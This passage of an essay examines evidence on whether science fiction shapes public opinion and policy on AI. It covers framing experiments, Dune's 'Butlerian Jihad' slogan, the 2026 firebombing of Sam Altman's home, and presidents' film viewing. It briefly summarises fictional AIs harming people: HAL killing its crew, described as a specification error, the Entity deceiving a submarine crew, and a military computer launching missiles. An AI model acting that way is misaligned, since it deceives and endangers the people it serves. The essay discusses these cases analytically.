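The only reliable difference was between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the frightening one, and it was small. Neither group differed reliably from people who read neither sentence, so the difference may have come from more favorable views in the first group, less favorable views in the second, or both.

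On average, pictures made no reliable difference to support, but some combinations of picture and text did. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI may not know what to conclude from a picture unless they also read a sentence with a similar message. If so, a photograph of the Terminator could make an article about the dangers of AI more persuasive but do little to weaken a hopeful one.

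The gap of nearly half a point exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest about 0.3 points above the lowest. The pairing probably mattered, since the researchers' test of the whole pattern gave a p value of .01. But the highest and lowest groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap doesn't measure how much Skynet added to the warning's effect.

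The group that read both sentences is the most relevant to ambivalence. Its average support was close to that of the group that read neither. The two messages may have had no effect, or they may have left people with both stronger hopes and stronger fears, and a single support score can't distinguish these possibilities. Answers in this group were slightly less spread out than in the group that read neither, so the messages don't seem to have split people into supporters and opponents.

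Obozintsev measured emotions as well as opinions in an experiment with students at an American university. An article that included both frames produced stronger positive emotions, and neither frame had any other discernible effect. The articles were not fiction, but the result suggests that a message can include the dangers without making people gloomier.

Labels from fiction have had even less effect than pictures. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of frightening people with science fiction. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question used dry military language for half the respondents and "lethal robots" for the other half. Another used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording changed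 the answers only slightly, by less than the survey's margin of error. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed such weapons.

Carpenter had considered that the label might either frighten people or make a serious subject sound silly. If it frightened some people and amused others, the two reactions could have cancelled out. Even so, changing the name would not have helped a campaigner increase public opposition.

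Kevin Young and Carpenter looked more closely at the role of films in a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so the list of films served as a reminder, and the other half gave their opinion first. Neither the reminder nor the label "killer robots" changed opinion in the sample as a whole.

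Young and Carpenter did find, however, that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted viewers only. The first finding is a correlation. The second is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to receive the reminder. But half the sample reported their viewing only after thinking about weapons, which may have brought more robot films to mind. Looking at subgroups after finding no overall effect also makes a chance result more likely.

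If the result is real, it fits the ease-of-recall explanation. A list of film titles contains no information about weapons, so it can only remind people of what they already know, and those who have seen many killer robots on screen have more to recall. But when the researchers asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that the public's opposition is due more to the weapons themselves than to any film.

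Opinions of these weapons can shift when people learn how an army would use them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments has depended on the context, although many of the scenarios involved terrorist targets, which may have raised approval. So fixed opinions probably don't explain the label's failure.

### Dystopian fiction and political violence

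The clearest effects of fiction come from stories in which AI is not the enemy. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with extracts from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite rules a future America and the heroine joins a rebellion. Participants read a passage from the novel and watched scenes from the film, then rated various actions against a government that people see as unjust on a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

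Across the three experiments, the average for violent protest was 27 among people who had seen the extracts and 21 among people who had seen nothing. For armed rebellion, the averages were 27 and 20. Opinions of civil disobedience didn't change, with averages of 73 and 74. Trust in politicians didn't fall either, although people often say dystopian fiction makes its audience cynical.

Each experiment also tested a different alternative explanation. In the first, extracts from *Divergent*, another dystopian series, had similar effects, so the result wasn't limited to one story. In the second, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, which suggests that on-screen violence wasn't enough without a political plot. In the third, some participants read and watched real news about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014. Jones and Paris concluded from this comparison,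 writing in Good Authority, that fiction is sometimes more powerful than news.

The figures support that conclusion only weakly. In the third experiment, the average score for violent protest was 30 in the fiction group, 25 in the group that saw nothing and 23 in the news group. The fiction group's score was significantly different, statistically, from the news group's but not from that of the group that saw nothing. Part of the gap between fiction and news therefore exists because the news group scored slightly below the group that saw nothing. The fiction and news groups also differed in party affiliation. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which test only for a difference in the predicted direction and make it easier to reach significance.

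In the pooled result, which is stronger, participants became more accepting of what the heroes do but not more pessimistic about politics in general. If AI fiction works in the same way, its effect may depend more on whom the audience supports than on how dangerous the machine is. Someone who watches humans fight Skynet might become more willing to accept drastic action against AI, while someone who wants Ava to escape from Nathan's house might become more willing to give machines rights. Nobody has tested this, and a question about whether AI is good or bad for society would probably not detect either effect.

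### How large the effects are

Researchers use the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person, to compare results from different scales. Young and Carpenter's summary and Mara and Appel's abstract give no effect sizes. The figures for Appel and colleagues and for Jones and Paris are rough conversions from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Main result | Last measured |
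|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | 56 students | A full film with a friendly robot | Willingness to use a care robot about 0.17 standard deviations higher, which could be chance | After two weeks |
| Mara and Appel | 75 people at a museum | A short story about a robot | The robot seemed less eerie | Same visit |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 American adults | One or two sentences, with or without pictures | Support for AI 0.17 standard deviations higher after the hopeful text than after the warning; no overall effect of pictures | Immediately |
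| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 American adults | The label "killer robots"; a list of films | No overall effect; more opposition to autonomous weapons among heavy viewers after the reminder | Immediately |
| Jones and Paris | 272 adults and over 700 people of college age | Extracts from dystopian novels and films | Acceptance of political violence roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher | Same session |

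The film about a care robot and the choice between two sentences about AI had effects of about the same size. Only the effect of the sentences was statistically significant, because about 1,000 people each read one of them, whereas only 56 people watched the films. An experiment needs around 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. With fewer than 30 in each group, the difference would have to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to give the same chance.

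Within two standard errors, *Robot and Frank* could therefore have lowered willingness by about a third of a point or raised it by two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. The experiment doesn't establish whether films affect what people want from technology, although a reader might conclude from the indirect effect alone that they do.

The outcomes differ as much as the sizes. A person could find a robot less eerie and still oppose its use in war, or accept violence against a tyrant and have no feelings about computers. The samples differ too. The studies by Bingaman and colleagues and by Young and Carpenter used broad samples of Americans, while the participants in the film experiment were aged 18 to 33 and mostly women. Few people that young have thought much about care in old age, so their answers may have been easier to change, or they may have cared less about the subject.

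Based on one experiment outside AI, science fiction may be less persuasive than other fiction. Appel and colleagues describe work by Rapp and others, who put the same information into realistic and fantastic stories. People used information from both kinds of story to answer questions about the real world, but they relied less on the fantastic ones. Readers may keep facts about an imaginary world separate from facts about their own. This effect may be weaker for a film like *Ex Machina*, which is set in what looks like the present.

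### Experiments since 2023

Since ChatGPT made AI a common topic of debate, experimenters have focused more on warnings and news articles than on films. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group read "Doomsday" articles about severe risks from AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers gave each AI expert one of four non-fiction passages, including a vivid scenario of the near future.

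Among recent studies, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* comes closest to testing fiction. It compared several accounts of harm from AI, and the most compelling was an invented story set in the future, with an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. This agrees with Jones and Paris's suggestion that made-up events can affect people at least as much as real ones. But people can find a story compelling without changing their minds about AI, and this story was about a chemical weapon rather than machines taking over.

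Researchers could test the effect of *Ex Machina* directly by showing it to several hundred people and a film without AI to several hundred others, then asking separately how hopeful and how afraid each person is about superintelligence. The two scores would help them distinguish viewers who had become more afraid from those who had become less hopeful. They would also need to ask whose side each viewer took, because people who sympathised with Ava and people who sympathised with Caleb might change their views in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. A comparison film with a friendly AI would help separate the effect of the plot from the effect of thinking about AI for two hours.

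In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose going further and letting people experience a simulated future technology. Experimenters would randomly vary features of the simulated future and measure how participants think and behave in it. Rahwan and colleagues think worries about validity have put many scientists off this kind of work, and they suggest limiting which technologies are studied and using more immersive methods. Superintelligence would be especially difficult to study this way because someone would have to decide how the simulated machine behaves. Participants would then be reacting to that person's idea of superintelligence, much as a film audience does.

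### One viewing and decades of exposure

The effect of one more story doesn't reveal what decades of stories have done together.

Suppose someone's first film about a robot uprising makes them one point more afraid, and each later film adds half as much as the one before. After ten films they are almost two points more afraid, but an eleventh would add only about a thousandth of a point. An experimenter who showed them the eleventh film would find no effect, even though films had caused all of the extra fear. Now suppose every film adds one point, but the effect wears off within a week. The experimenter would find a clear effect every time, yet someone who last saw such a film a month ago would be no more afraid than someone who had never seen one.

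Jones and Paris recorded who already knew *The Hunger Games*, which gives a little evidence about the first possibility, that earlier exposure had used up the effect. If it had, the extracts should have affected those people less. On a combined measure, the extracts raised acceptance of violent actions by about 8 points among people who knew the series and about 2 points among people who didn't. This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that familiarity weakened the effect. Young and Carpenter's reminder also worked only on people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. Perhaps a short extract or a list of titles has the most effect when it can revive many memories.

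There is less evidence on how quickly the effects fade. Only Appel and colleagues followed up with their participants, who after two weeks mainly had a better idea of what a care robot does. In earlier work, Appel and Richter reported that the persuasive effects of stories can even grow with time. If so, a questionnaire given right after a film would underestimate them.

A single viewing can't test cultivation either, because cultivation depends on repetition. A viewer who sees one machine turn on its maker can attribute it to that machine or that maker, and has no pattern to generalise from until they have seen it happen in many films. An experiment could approximate repeated exposure by assigning people a different film every week for several months, but it couldn't remove the influence of what they had seen, read or heard from friends since childhood.

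Researchers can follow people for longer if they let them choose their own fiction. Free Malaysia Today's *How ‘Black Mirror’ could make you feel more connected to humanity* (2025) describes a study in which researchers questioned 543 university students three times over two months about the science fiction they had recently consumed. The students chose it themselves, so self-selection is again a problem. The researchers examined whether it made the students feel part of a shared humanity, and did not study their opinions of AI.

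## How Dune and other fiction have been used in politics

Claims that a story changed politics rest on individual cases, because nobody can test them with a randomised experiment. Many of these claims are weak. James Pethokoukis's *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), an essay by an American writer on economic policy, begins with the idea that Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan might have come from *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 spy film featuring a ray weapon. Pethokoukis admits he wants this to be true. Reagan acted in the film, but he announced the plan 43 years later, and the United States had already built and closed a missile-defence site in the 1970s.

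### A test for influence

Three questions help to sort claims that a story influenced someone's political position. Did the person know the story before taking the position? Did they say it mattered to them? Would they have decided differently without it, or did it only supply words for a view they already held?

The answer to the first question is yes for *Murder in the Air*, but it is also yes for hundreds of other films that Reagan had seen by 1983. What people say about a story is better evidence, especially if they said it at the time. The most important question is whether they would have decided differently if they hadn't known the story. Nobody can answer that with certainty, so researchers can only look at what the person thought beforehand, what else was pushing them toward the same decision, and what similar people did without the story.

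A story may matter even if it only supplied words. A memorable name can help supporters of an idea find each other, and it can give their argument new associations. In that case the story has affected how the idea spreads, but the name's popularity isn't evidence that people hold the idea because of the story. A story could also change when people act, or which part of a problem they notice, even if they would have acted at some point anyway.

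### From "Darwin among the Machines" to a slogan

The call for a war on machines is about a century older than *Dune*. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Applying Darwin's new theory to machines, he argued that they were improving much faster than animals, with people doing the breeding, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, because they would need them. Even so, Butler called for an immediate "war to the death" until every machine was gone. He added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved they were already the machines' servants.

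It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines are more like extra limbs people have made for themselves. In *Erewhon* he turned the war into satire, with a country that has destroyed its advanced machines and is horrified by a visitor's watch.

*Dune* doesn't explain the name of the Butlerian Jihad. Many readers assume that Herbert named it after Samuel Butler, and it would be a remarkable coincidence otherwise, but in the later prequels the name comes from Serena Butler, the mother of the murdered child. Samuel Butler feared that machines would outgrow everyone, including their owners, whereas Herbert's character Mohiam complains that some people used machines to enslave others.

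In 2023 the journalist Michael Cuenco published "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I." in the magazine *Compact*. As Pethokoukis describes it, Cuenco saw the revolt as a chance for a "class truce" that would unite everyone who stood to lose from AI against those who stood to profit. He also wanted policymakers to make preventing human-level AI an explicit aim. That aim is more or less in *Dune*, but the class truce isn't, since Herbert's survivors ended up under an emperor and hereditary nobles. Cuenco seems to have borrowed a name from the story for his own populist argument about work and wealth.

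By 2026, someone who said they supported the Butlerian Jihad could want a law, a demonstration or a riot, or could be joking. The AI critic Émile Torres predicted on X that masses of people would fight a "posthuman elite" in a "bloody-if-need-be Butlerian jihad". In *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, the podcast CounterVortex (2026) applied the phrase to a wave of protests against AI, while deploring other responses as desperate and counterproductive. Its host, Bill Weinberg, named both Butler and Herbert as prophets of the situation.

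McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, argues that most of these people have misread Herbert. In McBryde's reading, the revolt was about domination and targeted the people who used the machines. McBryde also points to Herbert's last *Dune* novel, *Chapterhouse: Dune*, in which a character unflatteringly attributes the force behind the Jihad to "mob motivation".

This is a fair account of Herbert's doubts, but McBryde goes too far in claiming that the machines were never the target. People did destroy them, and the commandment that survived forbids making them. Those who use the commandment as a slogan against AI quote it accurately but leave out the novel's evidence that the ban didn't end domination.

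### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a jug of kerosene. He had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online and, according to The Guardian's *How a Fiery Attack on Sam Altman’s Home Unfolded* (2026), was carrying a document that condemned AI and called for killing AI executives.

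State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May, as Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm. On 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now being treated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

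Moreno-Gama's own account of how he came to worry about AI begins with ChatGPT, although his alias makes this look like the clearest case of *Dune* influencing someone's politics. A podcast had interviewed him in January, before the attack, for an episode on political violence. In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), he says he first thought ChatGPT was the greatest thing on earth, because he could cheat on his homework with it. He became curious about how it worked and started watching debates on YouTube, where he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but he thought the replies were poor.

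He told the interviewer that the arguments of Yudkowsky and two other prominent AI critics, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, "really got me into it". *Dune* doesn't come up in the published interview. Longview Investigations, which produces the podcast, inferred from his username that he was "apparently" a fan. In an online essay excerpted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he argued from history that advanced civilisations tend to conquer less advanced ones. He also praised the kind of warrior who will kill for his ideas.

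On this evidence, *Dune* gave him a name for a fear that came from somewhere else. This isn't certain, because nobody has established when he first read or watched *Dune*, the podcast published an edited interview, and the interviewer didn't ask about novels. One could argue that he got the fear from Yudkowsky's arguments, but that *Dune* let him see himself as fighting in a holy war, which sounds nobler than arson. Jones and Paris did find that people became slightly more accepting of rebellion after seeing fictional heroes rebel.

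But their participants only shifted their answers by a few points on a slider, which is much less drastic than buying kerosene. He also had a real person in mind, Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. He had written online about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", though in January he told the podcast that he had only meant to be provocative. And if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, neither the novel nor the arguments may explain much.

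Two groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack and had to explain their connection to him. One was PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems by lawful means. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that he had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one of them. He had no role in the group and attended no events, and PauseAI banned him after the attack. The other group was Stop AI, which protests outside the companies' offices. It said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes, and stopped posting.

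Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reported the views of two researchers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has long criticised both groups, said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. They disagreed about the effect of non-fiction, and neither blamed Herbert.

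In his own response, Altman compared the struggle to control artificial general intelligence to the effect of Tolkien's ring of power. He said the answer was for "no one to have the ring", by which he meant sharing the technology widely and keeping it under democratic control. As The Decoder pointed out, he had expressed many of these views before, so the comparison mainly restated them in Tolkien's terms. His solution also differs from the one in *The Lord of the Rings*, where nobody can safely share the ring and the heroes have to destroy it.

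### The encyclical and the superintelligence bill

On 25 May 2026 the Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), on protecting human dignity in an age of AI. McBryde describes users of X and Instagram gleefully announcing that the Pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune*. The joke works because the novel's ban on such machines is a commandment in a holy book. Some people illustrated it with pictures of Timothée Chalamet as Paul Atreides, which Nasha Niva noted was an anachronism, since Paul lives thousands of years after the revolt. The later jihad fought in Paul's name is not against machines.

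Leo's readers made the comparison with *Dune*. In the extracts published by LaPresse (2026), his own image of human overreach is the Tower of Babel. He doesn't call for the destruction of AI, and Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* quotes him as writing that technology is not "inherently evil". He doesn't think it can be neutral either, since its makers, funders, regulators and users all shape what it becomes. He criticises transhumanism and posthumanism and, according to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, counters them with the view that people fulfil their potential in Christ and the Church.

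Catholic teaching explains *Magnifica humanitas* well enough without science fiction. According to ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, the Church had been working on AI since Francis's papacy, and Leo chose his name partly after Leo XIII, who wrote an encyclical about the effects of the Industrial Revolution. If anything in the letter resembles *Dune*, it is the attention to who pays for machines and who uses them. That is close to Mohiam's warning, which the people announcing a holy war on computers mostly missed.

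The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. Pethokoukis writes that the prohibition in *Dune* has "found its way into legislation", but his only evidence is the resemblance. A more obvious source is the Future of Life Institute's campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence, which began in October 2025 out of concern about extinction and loss of control. Polls had also suggested that many voters would support at least a pause.

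The two bans also differ in scope. Herbert's commandment covers any machine made in the likeness of a human mind, and the people of *Dune* train mentats because they can't use even ordinary computers. The bill covers only superintelligence. A company could obey it and still use today's AI to watch its workers or manipulate its customers, so the bill would do little about the danger Mohiam describes, and someone who took their politics from *Dune* would probably have written it differently.

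### Pethokoukis's case for *Foundation*

Pethokoukis wants Americans to take guidance from another classic, Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon uses psychohistory, a science of mass behaviour, to foresee the fall of a galactic empire, and sets up a colony to shorten the dark age that will follow. The colony faces a series of "Seldon crises". Each looks fatal, but larger forces are already working toward recovery, and the main danger is that frightened people will act rashly.

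Pethokoukis thinks the United States is in a similar crisis. Economic growth has been slow for two decades, 69% of Americans believe the country's best days are behind it, and people who see no growth tend to assume that others gain at their expense. Advanced AI could bring growth back, so on this view a country that banned it out of fear would make the kind of mistake Seldon worried about.

The economic part of the argument deserves an answer, but it can be made without Asimov, and *Foundation* is an awkward guide to superintelligence. Seldon's followers can be patient because they know from his mathematics roughly how things will turn out, and nobody has done such mathematics for AI. The analogy also depends on the danger only looking existential, which is the point people disagree about. A superintelligence would also break two assumptions behind Seldon's plan. The first is that no individual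 has unheard-of powers. Psychohistory can predict crowds but not such an individual, so the plan nearly fails when a mutant called the Mule appears. The second, which a character recognises in a late sequel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), is that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy.

An opponent could do the same to *Dune* by pointing out that nobody in Herbert's universe had a chatbot. Readers of both novels have to decide for themselves whether the real situation is like the fictional one, and people generally seem to choose the novel that suits what they already think. According to Pethokoukis's subtitle, AI doomers "borrowed their script" from Herbert, but he shows only that they quote Herbert.

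The slogan may soon become more common. *Dune: Part Three*, the last of Denis Villeneuve's films, is due in cinemas in December 2026. The machines won't be in it, which already puzzles some viewers, so *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (Villar, 2026), prompted by the trailer's release, explains why. If people talk about the Butlerian Jihad much more after the film comes out but their answers to pollsters stay the same, that would suggest that the story mostly supplies vocabulary. A change in the polls would be harder to interpret, because much else is happening in AI at the same time.

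### Two presidents and a campaign

The best-documented case of a film affecting American technology policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot four days later to officials and members of Congress at a meeting about nuclear weapons. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

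Fifteen months after that, in September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. He had brought up *WarGames* himself, in front of witnesses, within days of seeing it. Without the film he would probably not have asked the question that week, and perhaps not at all. Experts had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written about it in 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him for their script. In a sense, Reagan received through the film an expert's warning that had not reached him through the usual channels.

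The policy might have been similar even if Reagan had not seen *WarGames*. The Pentagon had set up a computer security centre in 1981, and its staff would presumably have pressed for stronger rules anyway. The film may have affected the timing and the level of attention more than the content. The directive gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian systems, which doesn't follow from the film's plot and which Congress cut back in 1987.

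*WarGames* is also a film about AI, in which a military computer can't tell a simulation from a real war and tries to launch the missiles itself. But Reagan asked about the teenager who hacks into the computer. A story can influence a politician without the politician adopting its most prominent fear, so anyone who classified *WarGames* as a film about dangerous AI would have predicted the wrong directive.

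The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. In 2023, also at Camp David, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. On 30 October he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

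Reed's remark allows that Biden was probably worried about AI before he saw the film, and the record supports this. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film's release. Reed also mentioned other things that had impressed Biden, including fake images of himself and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The film may have made Biden more anxious or more interested, but it is hard to name anything in the order that depends on it. Unlike Reagan, he isn't on record as asking officials a question because of a film. The anecdote also comes from an aide who was explaining a new policy to reporters, and mentioning a film makes a policy easier to explain.

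*Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) reports that campaigners against autonomous weapons used fiction as common ground, because they could expect a diplomat or a journalist to know it already, but that fiction had not led them to the issue. The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and attended their main events as a participant. The campaigners themselves chose the name "killer robots", and Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote posts in 2014 with titles such as "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

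Some of the organisations involved had worked against landmines and cluster bombs, and opposing autonomous weapons continued that work. They would therefore probably have started the campaign without *The Terminator*, though perhaps under a less vivid name. In Carpenter's surveys, the campaign's name made hardly any difference to public opinion. It may still have helped the campaigners attract reporters, an effect that a survey of the public wouldn't detect.

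### Why individual cases mislead

People tell the story of Reagan and *WarGames* because something happened afterwards. Presidents watch many films, and when one of them sees a film about a dangerous computer and does nothing, nobody writes about it. A collection of anecdotes will therefore make fiction look influential even if it hardly ever is.

Suppose 200 officials watch a film about a rogue AI, and 20 of them support new AI rules within the year. A journalist could then write 20 stories about officials who saw the film and acted. But if 20 of every 200 officials who didn't watch it also supported new rules, the film changed nothing, even though each of the 20 who watched might sincerely remember it as a turning point. To tell whether the film had an effect, researchers also need to count the officials who watched it and did nothing, and those who never watched it. Case studies rarely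 include them.

The same goes for the alias. Many people have joked online about the Butlerian Jihad, and one person who used the name is accused of a violent attack. Nobody can say whether the name goes with a higher risk of violence without knowing how many others used it, or how many people with the same fears never mentioned *Dune*. Reporters noticed the name because of the arrest. If the accused had used a forgettable one, the attack would have been the same, but commentators would have had one less reason to discuss Herbert.

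Some influence also goes unreported. A civil servant who got an idea from a novel may prefer to cite a think tank, and a politician may have absorbed a story so long ago that its ideas now feel like common sense. Case studies miss this influence too because they work best on a sudden, remembered encounter with one film. They provide very little evidence about the slow effects that cultivation theory predicts.

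Carpenter's study avoids part of the problem because she chose people for their position in the campaign, whether or not fiction had mattered to them. This allowed her to find that fiction hadn't led them to the campaign. A similar study of AI policy would start with a list of everyone who drafted or voted on a particular bill, such as the one from Sanders and Casar, and ask each where their concern came from before mentioning any film. Some would misremember, but the sample would at least include people with nothing to say about *Dune*.

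## How AI researchers and developers regard fiction and their own work

Many people who build AI read science fiction, and a few have written it or advised film-makers. There is reasonable evidence that stories attract people to the field and some evidence that stories affect what they work on, but very little that stories convinced them the work is dangerous.

### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading for *What AI researchers read*, which they describe as a pilot study. They combine the interviews with older evidence and identify six areas in which literature plays a role: choice of career, research focus, community, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and ideas about the societies AI could produce.

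*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) mentions a researcher who traced her wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which feature the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, similarly said that Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) had started him thinking about how minds might work. People probably remember which books excited them when they were young, but interviews with AI researchers leave out the many people who read Asimov and went into other work.

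Stories seem to influence research questions less directly. A researcher in network technology told the interviewers that when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* came out, it made his team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their ideas. Another, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Literature other than science fiction is also relevant to the history of the field. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that reading literature influenced his life and work.

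Direct borrowing from fiction is very rare, according to Dillon, and many famous examples are wrong or exaggerated. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction with the idea. Minsky did try to build a space elevator, an idea from Clarke's fiction. He spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory working on a pulley for hauling things into space, but they failed.

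Fiction may have had a broader influence on the field's goals. *AI & SF?* (McCarty, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who defined AI as the attempt to get computers to act "the way they do in the movies". McCarty thinks Levesque was serious. If so, films have helped to set the field's goal, though they don't show how to reach it.

The six areas don't include beliefs about danger. The closest are ethical thinking and ideas about future societies. Researchers mentioned Andrei Tarkovsky's films and *Madame Bovary* for the first, and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels for the second. None of these works is about machines killing their makers, and many readers would like to live in the society Banks describes. However, the study wasn't about risk, and 20 interviews are too few to rule out an influence on fear.

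Some researchers may also read science fiction because of their job. Two communal areas at a major British AI centre are named after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she should read them. So even if AI researchers know a lot of science fiction, that wouldn't show that it led them into the field.

### What experts think of the stories the public hears

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020. Some worked in AI and computing, and others in fields such as literature, education and AI ethics. The interviewers asked which stories about AI are common, how they differ from reality, who tells them, and which stories are missing.

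The academics thought the common stories went to extremes, with AI either solving every problem or threatening everyone. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as care for the elderly or the freedom a self-driving car would give someone with poor eyesight. One participant called the shortage a "story crisis", though Chubb and colleagues doubt that "crisis" suits something so long-standing.

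*The Terminator* came up most often, followed by *2001* with its computer HAL. Almost all the participants said superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality, and one expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Another found predictions of doom "very annoying if you work in the field". They said this more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and some might answer differently now.

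One scientist found an engineering lesson in *2001*, interpreting HAL's killing of the crew as the result of a system that ranked the mission above their lives, which the scientist called "an error of specification". AI safety researchers have a similar worry, that a machine may do what its instructions say and not what people wanted. Someone can therefore think that films mislead the public about AI and still take seriously one of the dangers they depict.

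Participants also mentioned *Ex Machina*. Chubb and colleagues cite it as an example of films sexualising female robots, and note the male-dominated world that its robot, Ava, seems to threaten. Murray Shanahan, whose book helped to inspire the film, was more interested in its treatment of consciousness. Neither comment suggests that the film changed a researcher's estimate of the danger from AI.

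The participants were mostly describing an influence on other people. Psychologists use the term "third-person effect" for the common belief that media sway others more than oneself, and experts may be especially prone to it when the subject is their own field. The interviews are good evidence that experts blame films for public fear, but they don't establish that films cause it, and the surveys of viewers gave little support for that idea.

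### Good, Minsky and Vinge

Stanley Kubrick consulted both Minsky and the British mathematician I. J. Good while making *2001*. Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

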